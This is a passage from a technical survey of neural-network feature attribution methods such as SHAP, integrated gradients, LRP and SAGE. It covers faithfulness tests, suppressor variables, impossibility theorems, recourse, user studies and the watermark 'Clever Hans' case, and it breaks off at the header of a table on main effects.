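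In their own test, which replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the scrambling test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result of the scrambling test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images were designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

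The objections rule out using the scrambling test to rank methods, but Binder and colleagues don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the network's weights. Their patch test also has a flaw, because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, photographs in the standard collections contain a single class of object. A map that outlines the main object will do well on these photographs whatever class it is meant to explain, since blurring that object hurts the prediction. The near-identical maps for different classes are a more serious problem, because a user who asks why the network chose "cat" over "dog" learns nothing from them.

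### Data with known answers

In other tests, a researcher creates a task where only certain inputs matter and checks whether the attribution method credits them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends trying any new measure of faithfulness on such tasks before applying it to natural data.

A network can solve a task in an unintended way. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that even 100% accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned the rule that generated the labels. It therefore designs both the network and the data by hand, so that the correct attributions are certain. Failing this test is evidence against a method, but hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones, so a method that passes may still fail on other networks.

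Arras and colleagues tested attributions for language models on natural sentences in which the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are". The correct form depends on the subject. For about 29,000 sentences, they attributed the difference between the two forms' logits to the input tokens. The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. The LRP variant in the table holds attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. ALTI-Logit also holds them fixed, but doesn't trace relevance back through the MLP blocks.

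| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| LRP | 69% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient (size only) | 78% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The best method depends on the model family, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Gradient times input did little better than chance on GPT-2, as did the gradient on Llama. Scores also depend on the measure. No method scored above 0.61 on a measure that rewards positive relevance for the subject and zero or negative relevance for every other token, and random numbers score 0.50 on it.

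The answer key used to score attributions can itself be wrong. An earlier version of this benchmark took the first subject in a sentence as the correct one, even if it belonged to a different verb. With the corrected key, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT2-small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure of how highly the subject ranks. The new key still assumes that models follow the grammar. In "The students who were late have apologised", a model could choose "have" because of "were", and an attribution that revealed this would lose points.

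### Suppressor variables

The choice of answer key is also at the center of a dispute about suppressor variables. A suppressor says nothing about the target by itself, but helps a model remove noise from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two inputs. Let y be the target and x2 a disturbance that is independent of it, and suppose the first input measures the target minus the disturbance:

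x1 = y − x2

The best model is f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, which cancels the disturbance and returns y exactly. On its own, x2 does not help predict y.

Suppose y = 1 and x2 = 3, so x1 = −2. If y and x2 are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, and the baseline is zero, the methods give:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP's basic rule, integrated gradients | −2 | 3 | 1 |
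| Baseline and interventional SHAP | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every method gives the suppressor, x2, more credit than x1, the input that contains the signal. Conditional SHAP does so because the expected output given x1 = −2 alone is −1. Adding x2 second raises this to 1, a gain of 2, and adding it first changes nothing, so x2's average contribution is 1.

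Haufe and colleagues show that this happens with a wide range of popular methods. In a more realistic case, a disease depends on blood pressure, which normally rises with age, but not on age itself. A good model uses age to work out what blood pressure is normal for the patient's age, so age receives credit. A doctor might conclude that age is a risk factor. Similarly, an auditor might conclude that a model discriminates by sex when it is in fact removing the influence of sex from another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that looking only at the top-ranked features usually doesn't help; in the example above, the suppressor is the top-ranked feature.

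Neither deletion tests nor retraining detects the problem. Setting x2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to −2, so a deletion test confirms that x2 matters. With retraining, the best model that uses only x1 predicts x1/2, and its average squared error is half the variance of y instead of zero.

The model does use x2, in the sense that raising x2 from 3 to 4 while holding x1 fixed raises the output by 1. Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they question what "using" a feature means here. If the disturbance itself rose from 3 to 4, x1 would fall from −2 to −3 and the output would stay at 1.

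Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the model and true to the data supports the reply for interventional SHAP. It doesn't fully settle the matter, because conditional SHAP is supposed to be true to the data and gives x2 all the credit.

Haufe and colleagues favor methods such as Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each input separately. Here it gives x2 zero because x2 is unrelated to the output. But if x2 were a copy of x1 and the model used only x1, Pattern would credit x2 as well. Pattern shows which inputs carry information about the target, so it would mislead someone who needs to know which inputs the formula depends on. Crediting a suppressor correctly describes the formula, but that credit should not be treated as evidence about the disease, the applicant or whatever else the model predicts.

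### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often rank features differently for the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) used simulations to investigate why it happens. They generated data in which each feature had its own separate effect on the target, trained small networks, and checked whether each feature's attributions rose and fell with its true effect. They repeated the main experiments 200 times with 12 features.

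Much of the disagreement came from baselines. Suppose a feature adds its own value to the output and averages 2 in the data. When the feature is near its average, gradient times input gives it an attribution of about 2, because the implicit baseline is zero. Integrated gradients with the average as its baseline gives it about 0. The two attributions differ by a constant, so they rise and fall together across the data, but the feature may rank first in one explanation and last in the other. Rescaling every numerical feature to an average of zero removed most such differences.

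Other differences were errors. Gradient times input, which equals LRP's basic rule in these networks, became unreliable when effects were nonlinear, and LRP's alpha-beta rule did little better than guessing on nonlinear effects. Integrated gradients with average baselines and the fast approximations of SHAP stayed close to the true effects. The plain gradient was bad at measuring a feature's effect on one prediction but very good at separating the 10 features that mattered from the 10 that did not, at least for linear and categorical effects.

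Koenen and Wright conclude that baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their simulations contained no interactions or correlated features, however. When effects simply add up, integrated gradients and SHAP with the same baseline always agree, so the study could not detect disagreements that come from sharing credit between inputs that work together. The earlier results for the min function at (1, 3) include several kinds of disagreement:

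| Comparison | Attributions | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) and from (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Baseline |
| Integrated gradients and exact SHAP from (0, 0) | (1, 0) and (½, ½) | Rule for sharing credit |
| DeepSHAP and exact SHAP from (0, 0) | (1, 0) and (½, ½) | Approximation error |
| Alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0) on networks A and B | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | How the network computes the function |

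Only DeepSHAP is wrong by its own standard. If two methods disagree, a user can first recompute both with the same baseline, then increase the number of steps or samples. Any remaining difference comes from the methods' rules or from an approximation that more samples can't fix.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) looks for another source of disagreement, a method's tendency to favor certain words or positions in a text. In one of its tasks, no word or position predicts the label, so the task gives no reason to favor any of them.

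Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) examined probes, small models that take a language model's internal features as input. It compared the probes' attributions for 116 features with the effects of steering, which changes a feature's activation directly. For a linear probe, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same attributions. These had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the steering effects and about zero (−0.05) with their direction. The probe's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

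Part of this failure may come from the comparison itself. In a linear model, the effect of raising a feature always has the same sign as the feature's weight, but the attribution has the opposite sign when the feature is below the baseline. However, the correlation for size was also only 0.28 for a nonlinear probe, which leaves most of the variation in the steering effects unexplained.

### Studies with human users

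An attribution can be faithful to the network and still not help the people who use it. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make a BERT model less confident in its prediction, while keeping the opinion clear to a human reader. Attributions from LIME and integrated gradients did not help them, but a linear model trained to imitate BERT did, because it gave each word one weight that applied to all reviews. They had to predict how BERT would respond to a changed text, and attributions for the original text were a poor guide to that.

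The evidence on debugging and decisions is also discouraging. Galinkin cites research showing that data scientists misused and over-relied on tools such as SHAP. In other studies, people trusted a model more when it came with an explanation, even if the explanation was wrong or random. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no link between providing explanations and how well people and AI perform together. In one of them, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

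Explanations look better when users are asked to rate them. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people choose which words to group before computing attributions for a language model. Participants rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those from two automatic methods, one of them a version of SHAP. These ratings measure how useful an explanation seems. People also trust random explanations, which is a reason not to treat the ratings as evidence of better decisions.

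## What one attribution says about behaviour at other inputs

People often look to an attribution to answer questions about inputs other than the one it explains. For example, a rejected applicant may ask whether a higher income would have helped, or an auditor may ask whether changing the postcode would change the model's output.

Compare min(x1, x2) with the linear function g(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)/4. Both output 1 at (1, 3) and at (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives:

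| Input | min | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Someone who has only the outputs and the average attributions can't tell the two functions apart. But raising x1 from 1 to 2 at (1, 3) increases min to 2 and g to only 1.25.

Two different functions can also have the same attributions at a single input. At (1, 3), the function that returns x1 has the same output as min and the same integrated gradients, (1, 0). Lowering x2 to 0 reduces min to 0 but leaves the other function at 1. SHAP gives (½, ½) for both min and x1/2 + x2/6 at (1, 3). Lowering x1 to 0 reduces min to 0 but the other function only to ½.

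### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, has this problem.

Three functions of a single feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution of x | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
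| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 3 × ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In all three cases, x is the only feature and the output rose by 1, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1. But raising x further increases the first output, leaves the second unchanged and reduces the third.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the problem as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, for example that raising x from 2 to 3 raises the output, or that it lowers the output. A decision rule takes the attributions and picks one hypothesis, possibly with some randomness. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models for which the first hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the same for the second hypothesis. The theorem is that, for a rich enough class of models,

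specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and randomly picks the second hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. No rule based on the attributions can improve on such guessing.

The table contains the core of the proof. The first and third functions have the same attribution, so any rule picks "lowers" with the same probability q for both. It is right with probability q for the third function and 1 − q for the first, and these add up to 1. For a model with many features, the construction has three steps:

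1. Choose how the output should respond to each feature near the input.
2. Bend the function elsewhere, so that each feature's total effect between the baseline and the input stays the same.
3. Add up these functions, one for each feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature the change in its own function, so the attributions stay the same too.

The second step of the construction requires inputs outside the region where the first step has fixed the response. If SHAP averages over many baselines, for example, some of them must lie outside that region. The class of models must also be flexible enough for the construction. Small ReLU networks are sufficient, because they can produce any function of one feature that consists of a few straight segments.

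A linear model responds to each feature at the same rate everywhere, so a user who knows that the model is linear can use one attribution to predict its response at any input. For g at (1, 3), dividing the attributions of 0.25 and 0.75 by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 3, gives 0.25 for each feature, which is exactly how much the output rises per unit.

Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst model in each group, which might be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result. If half the models a user encounters behave like the first function in the table and half like the third, every rule is right half the time.

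### Unused features and advice on changing an outcome

The theorem also applies to the search for spurious features, which a model should not rely on. In the table's second function, x has an attribution of 1 although the output is flat around the input. The function x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so x receives an attribution of 0, even though the output falls to −1 at x = 3. An auditor therefore can't treat a zero as proof that the model ignores a feature. Because integrated gradients and interventional SHAP satisfy the dummy axiom, a nonzero value from either one proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, though perhaps not near this input.

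A third application is recourse, which is advice on how to obtain a different outcome. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe a lending model that approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. In their data, 40 of 160 people meet both conditions, so the average output is 0.25. Take a rejected applicant who is over 60 and has less than 60,000. Setting either feature alone to the applicant's value brings the average output down to 0, so interventional SHAP gives each feature −0.125. Savings receive half of the total attribution, but saving more would not get the applicant approved, because the model rejects everyone over 60.

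The same thing happened with a model that Cheon and colleagues trained on a public credit dataset. For one rejected applicant, each of the four features with the largest SHAP values was either impossible to change, such as age, or could not be changed in a way that led to approval. Changing monthly income or the number of credit lines could have led to approval, but neither was among the four.

The attributions are still correct as an account of the prediction. All three functions in the table rose by 1 between the baseline and the input, and x caused the whole rise. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the attributions. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, but integrated gradients and SHAP have those properties.

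### Gradients and LRP

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. For the three functions in the table, the gradients at x = 2 are ½, 0 and −1, which correctly predict the effect of a small change. But the plain gradient has the saturation problem that integrated gradients was designed to solve.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, all approximate the model within some neighborhood. They differ in which neighborhood they use and how they measure the error. The gradient uses a tiny neighborhood, so it suits questions about tiny changes.

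Whether the theorem applies to LRP depends on the rule and on the network's biases. In ReLU networks the basic rule equals gradient times input, so it gives x relevances of 1, 0 and −2 in the three functions and assigns the rest of the output to the biases. The inputs' relevances therefore need not add up to the change in output when a network has biases, and the theorem does not apply to the basic rule there, but the rule has the gradient's weakness instead.

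In ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule is complete relative to a baseline of zero, but these networks are less flexible than the theorem requires. Doubling the input doubles every activation, so no neuron switches on or off along the line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore constant on that line, so integrated gradients equals gradient times input. This is why integrated gradients gave the correct effect of raising x1 in the min example, where networks A and B have no biases and an attribution of 1 over a distance of 1 implies a slope of 1.

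The alpha-beta rule depends on a network's weights as well as the function it computes, so a theorem about functions doesn't apply to it directly. The rule still gives a misleading result for network B, so this is not an advantage.

### Do trained networks behave like this?

The problem the theorem identifies seems to extend beyond functions built to mislead. In Bilodeau and colleagues' own experiments on networks, integrated gradients and SHAP were often close to random guessing. The study that compared SHAP values with the effects of steering a language model's features also found almost no agreement about direction. Training might still favor simpler functions, for which attributions are a better guide. The simulations by Koenen and Wright support this to some extent, but each feature in them had a separate effect, which is the most favorable case and more favorable than the networks Bilodeau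 and colleagues tested.

A similar objection came up in the dispute about irrelevant features, where critics could say that Huang and Marques-Silva had picked their examples from a small number of possible cases. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues that the failures are widespread and persist even when a limit on the slope prevents the output from changing abruptly.

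Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how simple a function has to be for an explanation to reveal anything at all about the rest of it, rather than testing one hypothesis. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the user already knows, and keep those that match the known prediction. They then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation "informative" if this last set is less complex than the one before it. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

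| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; nearly linear functions with tiny, steep wiggles | Linear functions; functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one for each feature | Decision trees of limited depth |

SHAP values can be exactly right at one input and still give no information about the model's behaviour at another. This is more surprising than the result for gradients, because SHAP runs the model on inputs far from the one it explains. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of points that share no feature value with the input while leaving those quantities unchanged.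 This is true even of sums of trees, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable at nearby inputs. The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion, because an explanation is uninformative only relative to a particular set of possible functions, and a user who knows how a network was trained knows more about it than that it is differentiable. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, and that the slopes of some accurate image classifiers change only slowly. They expect that integrated gradients might behave differently from plain gradients because its path covers more of the input space, but Bilodeau and colleagues'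 theorem still applies to integrated gradients.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns behavior across models instead of across inputs. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on either one. The paper gives a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that no ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when retraining produces a model that relies on the other feature.

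### Explanation cards

Several of the same researchers proposed a practical response in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026). Their example is a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and 0 for a 53-year-old. The doctor might infer that the model would predict a higher risk if the first patient were older.

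This inference is valid if the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate function of each feature. Otherwise, changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. In one example, the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed. This may be because the model treats chest pain during exercise as more serious at some ages than at others.

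The proposed explanation card shows the SHAP values of the patient's 50 nearest neighbors, along with the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when each neighbor's age varies. The doctor can use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of age only if these two values are close together.

Günther and colleagues also prove that a model is nearly additive in a region if each feature's SHAP value depends almost entirely on that feature. If the variance in each SHAP value that its own feature doesn't explain is at most ε, an additive model of the d features fits with an average squared error of at most d²ε, so the guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. For example, with ten features and a typical unexplained variation of 0.01 in each SHAP value, the bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1.

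The card's limits come from running the model at other ages, not from the SHAP values, so a doctor who only wants to know the effect of age could look at those runs and skip SHAP.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model at the inputs that matter for it. They show that repeating such evaluations can outperform more complex attribution methods.

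The number of evaluations needed to find a behavior depends on how rare it is. If 5% of the possible changes to a feature would reverse a decision, 59 random trials have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% would, it takes about 3,000 trials to have the same chance. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five features takes 100,000 evaluations.

Cheon and colleagues turn such queries into a responsiveness score, the probability that a random feasible change to one feature produces the desired outcome. In one of their examples, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1, while age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. If every feature scores 0, either nothing can change the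 decision or the applicant has to change several features at once.

Defining the task first also reduces how much information the queries must supply. A full ranking of 100 features contains about 525 bits, while the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats methods such as KernelSHAP and LIME, which hide random sets of features, as communication over a noisy channel. If an explanation requires more information than the queries deliver, no algorithm can recover it reliably. Finer superpixels can therefore make an image explanation worse, because they increase the number of features.

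Some users have no precise question yet and want to find out what might be worth testing. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that imperfection is not a good enough reason to reject explanation methods. This is a reasonable defense of using attributions to generate hypotheses, since the user can then test each one by running the model.

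Direct queries can also mislead if they change one input that could not change alone, such as one of the suppressor variables that Haufe and colleagues describe. The method of Cheon and colleagues allows for some links between inputs, so adding years to an applicant's account history also raises the applicant's age. Someone has to specify these links, because they aren't in the model.

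## Combining many attributions into an account of the whole model

To learn how a model behaves in general, a user can compute attributions for thousands of inputs and combine them. Averaging them is simplest but discards the most information. More elaborate methods sort similar attributions into separate groups, connect attributions to the model's internal units, or reconstruct the whole function from separate effects.

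### Averages of SHAP values

SHAP gives a list of values for each input, and averaging these lists produces a single list for the whole dataset. Marzouk and colleagues define a feature's global Shapley value as the average of its signed SHAP values over the data. Feature-importance charts more often average the absolute values.

The min function shows what each average hides. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. These are the interventional SHAP values for min(x1, x2) and for the mean of the two inputs:

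| Input | SHAP values for min(x1, x2) | SHAP values for (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.125, −0.125) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.375, 0.125) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 0) | (0.125, −0.375) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| (1, 1) | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| **Signed average** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Average of absolute values** | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The signed averages are zero because SHAP values measure departures from the model's average output. This holds for every feature of every model when the features are independent, and for conditional SHAP values even when the features are dependent.

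Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation, but the averages are still the same for both functions, even though x1 affects min only when x2 is 1 and affects the mean at every input. The averages also don't distinguish small, common effects from large, rare ones. A feature that changes every patient's risk score by 0.01 has the same average as one that changes the score of 1 patient in 100 by 1.

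Averages of heat maps have a similar problem. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, describe a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average heat map for ships just highlights the centre of the image.

### SAGE and credit for accuracy

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) divides the model's accuracy, instead of its output, among the features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). The value of a coalition, or set of features, is the amount by which knowing those features reduces the model's average error. SAGE needs labelled data as well as the model, and it produces one number per feature. *iSAGE* (2023) explains that if the features are independent,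 these numbers add up to the model's improvement over always predicting the mean.

Suppose a model computes x1 + x2, but the correct answer is just x1. The features are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability.

| Features known | Prediction | Average squared error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | x2 | 2 | −1 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 + x2 | 1 | 0 |

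Whichever feature is revealed first, knowing x1 improves the prediction by 1 and knowing x2 worsens it by 1, so their SAGE values are 1 and −1. The average absolute SHAP value is 1 for both features. SAGE values therefore show that the model's use of x2 makes its predictions worse, which an average of SHAP values can't show.

A similar method computes SHAP values for the error of each prediction and then averages them. Covert and his co-authors note that this takes more computation because it explains every prediction separately.

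SAGE doesn't show in which direction a feature moves the output, or for which inputs. It can also credit a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that most features end up with some importance, which makes the list hard to use. Sarpong and Commey warn against using global Shapley scores to choose which features to keep. Two identical features, for example, can share a large amount of credit even though dropping one would lose no information.

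### Clustering similar attributions

Clustering replaces the single average with several typical attributions. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, propose a method called Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for each input, take absolute values, and scale them to add up to 1.
2. Measure how differently each pair of attributions ranks the features, giving more weight to disagreements about important ones.
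3. Sort the attributions into K groups, and represent each group by its most central member.

The method produces K typical attributions, each with the inputs it describes. To test it, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data. In half the cases only feature A was informative, and in the rest only feature B was. From 2,000 test cases, GAM produced a group of 953 with 93% of the attribution on A and a group of 1,047 with 95% on B. An average over all the cases would have given each feature about half of the attribution. When A was informative for 75% of cases, the A group contained 72% of them.

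On the min function, clustering would separate inputs where integrated gradients attributes the output to x1 from those where it attributes it to x2. However, GAM discards signs, so it can group two inputs together even if the same feature raised one prediction and lowered the other. The user also has to choose the number of groups, K, although a standard measure of how well the groups separate can help.

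### The horse classifier and the watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied clustering to LRP heat maps. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that applies a linear classifier to a statistical summary of small image patches. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. Their preprint, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), reports nearly equal average precision for horses, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

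In the heat maps, the network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was mostly on a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The test photographs had them too, so ordinary test scores could not reveal the problem. The researchers called this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.

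They then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse.

The researchers had first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps. To search a whole dataset, they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

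1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to its nearest neighbors, and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that records the links, called the graph Laplacian.
4. Use the eigenvalues to decide how many groups there are, and inspect examples from each.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. If three maps are all linked to each other and two more are linked only to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the user looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

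SpRAy found four strategies for recognizing horses. Two relied on the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The third relied on the horse and rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other things found where people ride horses.

The same analysis also exposed a fault in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the output. This is better evidence than the horse case that clustering is useful, because people had inspected the maps manually and missed the fault.

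Researchers can also average relevance over known objects instead of whole images. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks learning the video game Breakout and tracked the average relevance of the ball, the paddle and the area where players dig a tunnel through the wall. Relevance moved to the tunnel area late in training, when the networks had learned to dig tunnels. Gradient maps did not show this change.

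### The 2026 re-examination

The horse case became a standard example of attribution revealing what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this interpretation with a controlled experiment. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained networks on three versions of the collection:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class.
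- **Balanced:** half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class.
- **No watermark:** none of the training images had one.

They trained 25 networks for each version and tested each network on all three versions. The table shows AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
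|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded images relied on the watermark, since their scores fell when it stopped predicting the class. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the maps for these networks than in the maps for the others.

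Clark and colleagues applied integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP and an older method, deconvolution, to each test image with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its pixels had about twice the average attribution, whichever images the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the training images were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

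A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps. The researchers conclude that attributions mainly highlight salient parts of the image, meaning those that are bright or sharply outlined. A second experiment, which changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for every method except deconvolution.

When the researchers combined the maps of 1,440 watermarked images by extracting their main pattern of variation, the watermark was still clearly visible in that pattern for all three kinds of training. A cluster of maps that highlight a tag is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the tag to predict the class.

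Part of the effect comes from the choice of baseline, since a black baseline favors bright pixels. When Clark and colleagues reversed the color encoding so that white was 0, GradientSHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did too, except in networks trained without watermarks. LRP with the alpha-beta rule and deconvolution still gave the watermarked area more attribution.

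The experiment has two limits as a test of faithfulness. The researchers used absolute attributions, so they could not detect whether the watermark counted for "dog" in one network and against it in another. The watermark also affected networks that had never trained on it. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 84.7 on the confounded images, so some of the attribution to the watermark in those networks may be correct.

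The finding about the horse classifier still stands after this experiment, because the edited photographs showed directly that the tag changed the prediction. But the experiment shows that the heat map alone would have been weak evidence. The contrast between the two original classifiers is also inconclusive, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for each.

A control model can help separate learned features from salient ones. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published in January 2026, sets up such a test of SpRAy, with one network trained on clean images and another on images where half of one class has a small gray square in the corner.

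### Concept relevance propagation

A cluster of maps shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network detected there. A dog's head might be relevant because of its fur, its eyes or its outline. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extends LRP to distinguish these cases. It works with channels, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in an image:

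1. Pass relevance back from the output to a hidden layer, and add it up for each channel.
2. Keep the relevance of one channel, set the others to zero, and continue to the pixels. This gives a separate map for that channel.
3. Search a dataset for the images in which the channel was most relevant, and display the parts that mattered.

The third step, called relevance maximization, lets a person guess what the channel represents. In one example, the channel for "fur" was more relevant to the prediction "dog" than the channel for "eye". An ordinary LRP map would not have shown this difference.

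In Network B at (1, 3), LRP's basic rule gives x2 a relevance of 0. Separate maps for the two hidden neurons would show that this is the sum of 3 through the first, ReLU(x2), and −3 through the second, ReLU(x2 − x1). A search through many inputs would show that the second neuron is most relevant where x2 exceeds x1 by the most, and a person could work out the neuron's role from that.

The method combines local attributions with evidence from a whole dataset. Its weak point is naming concepts, because a person may misread the examples and one channel can respond to several unrelated things. It also shows which channels mattered but not how earlier layers computed them.

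### Main effects and interactions

The most ambitious approach describes the whole function as a sum of separate effects. For two features, the decomposition is

f(x1, x2) = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

The constant is the average output. The main effect f1 is the change in the average output when x1 is known, and f2 is the same for x2. The interaction f12 is whatever remains. For min, with independent inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the terms are:

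| Input | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
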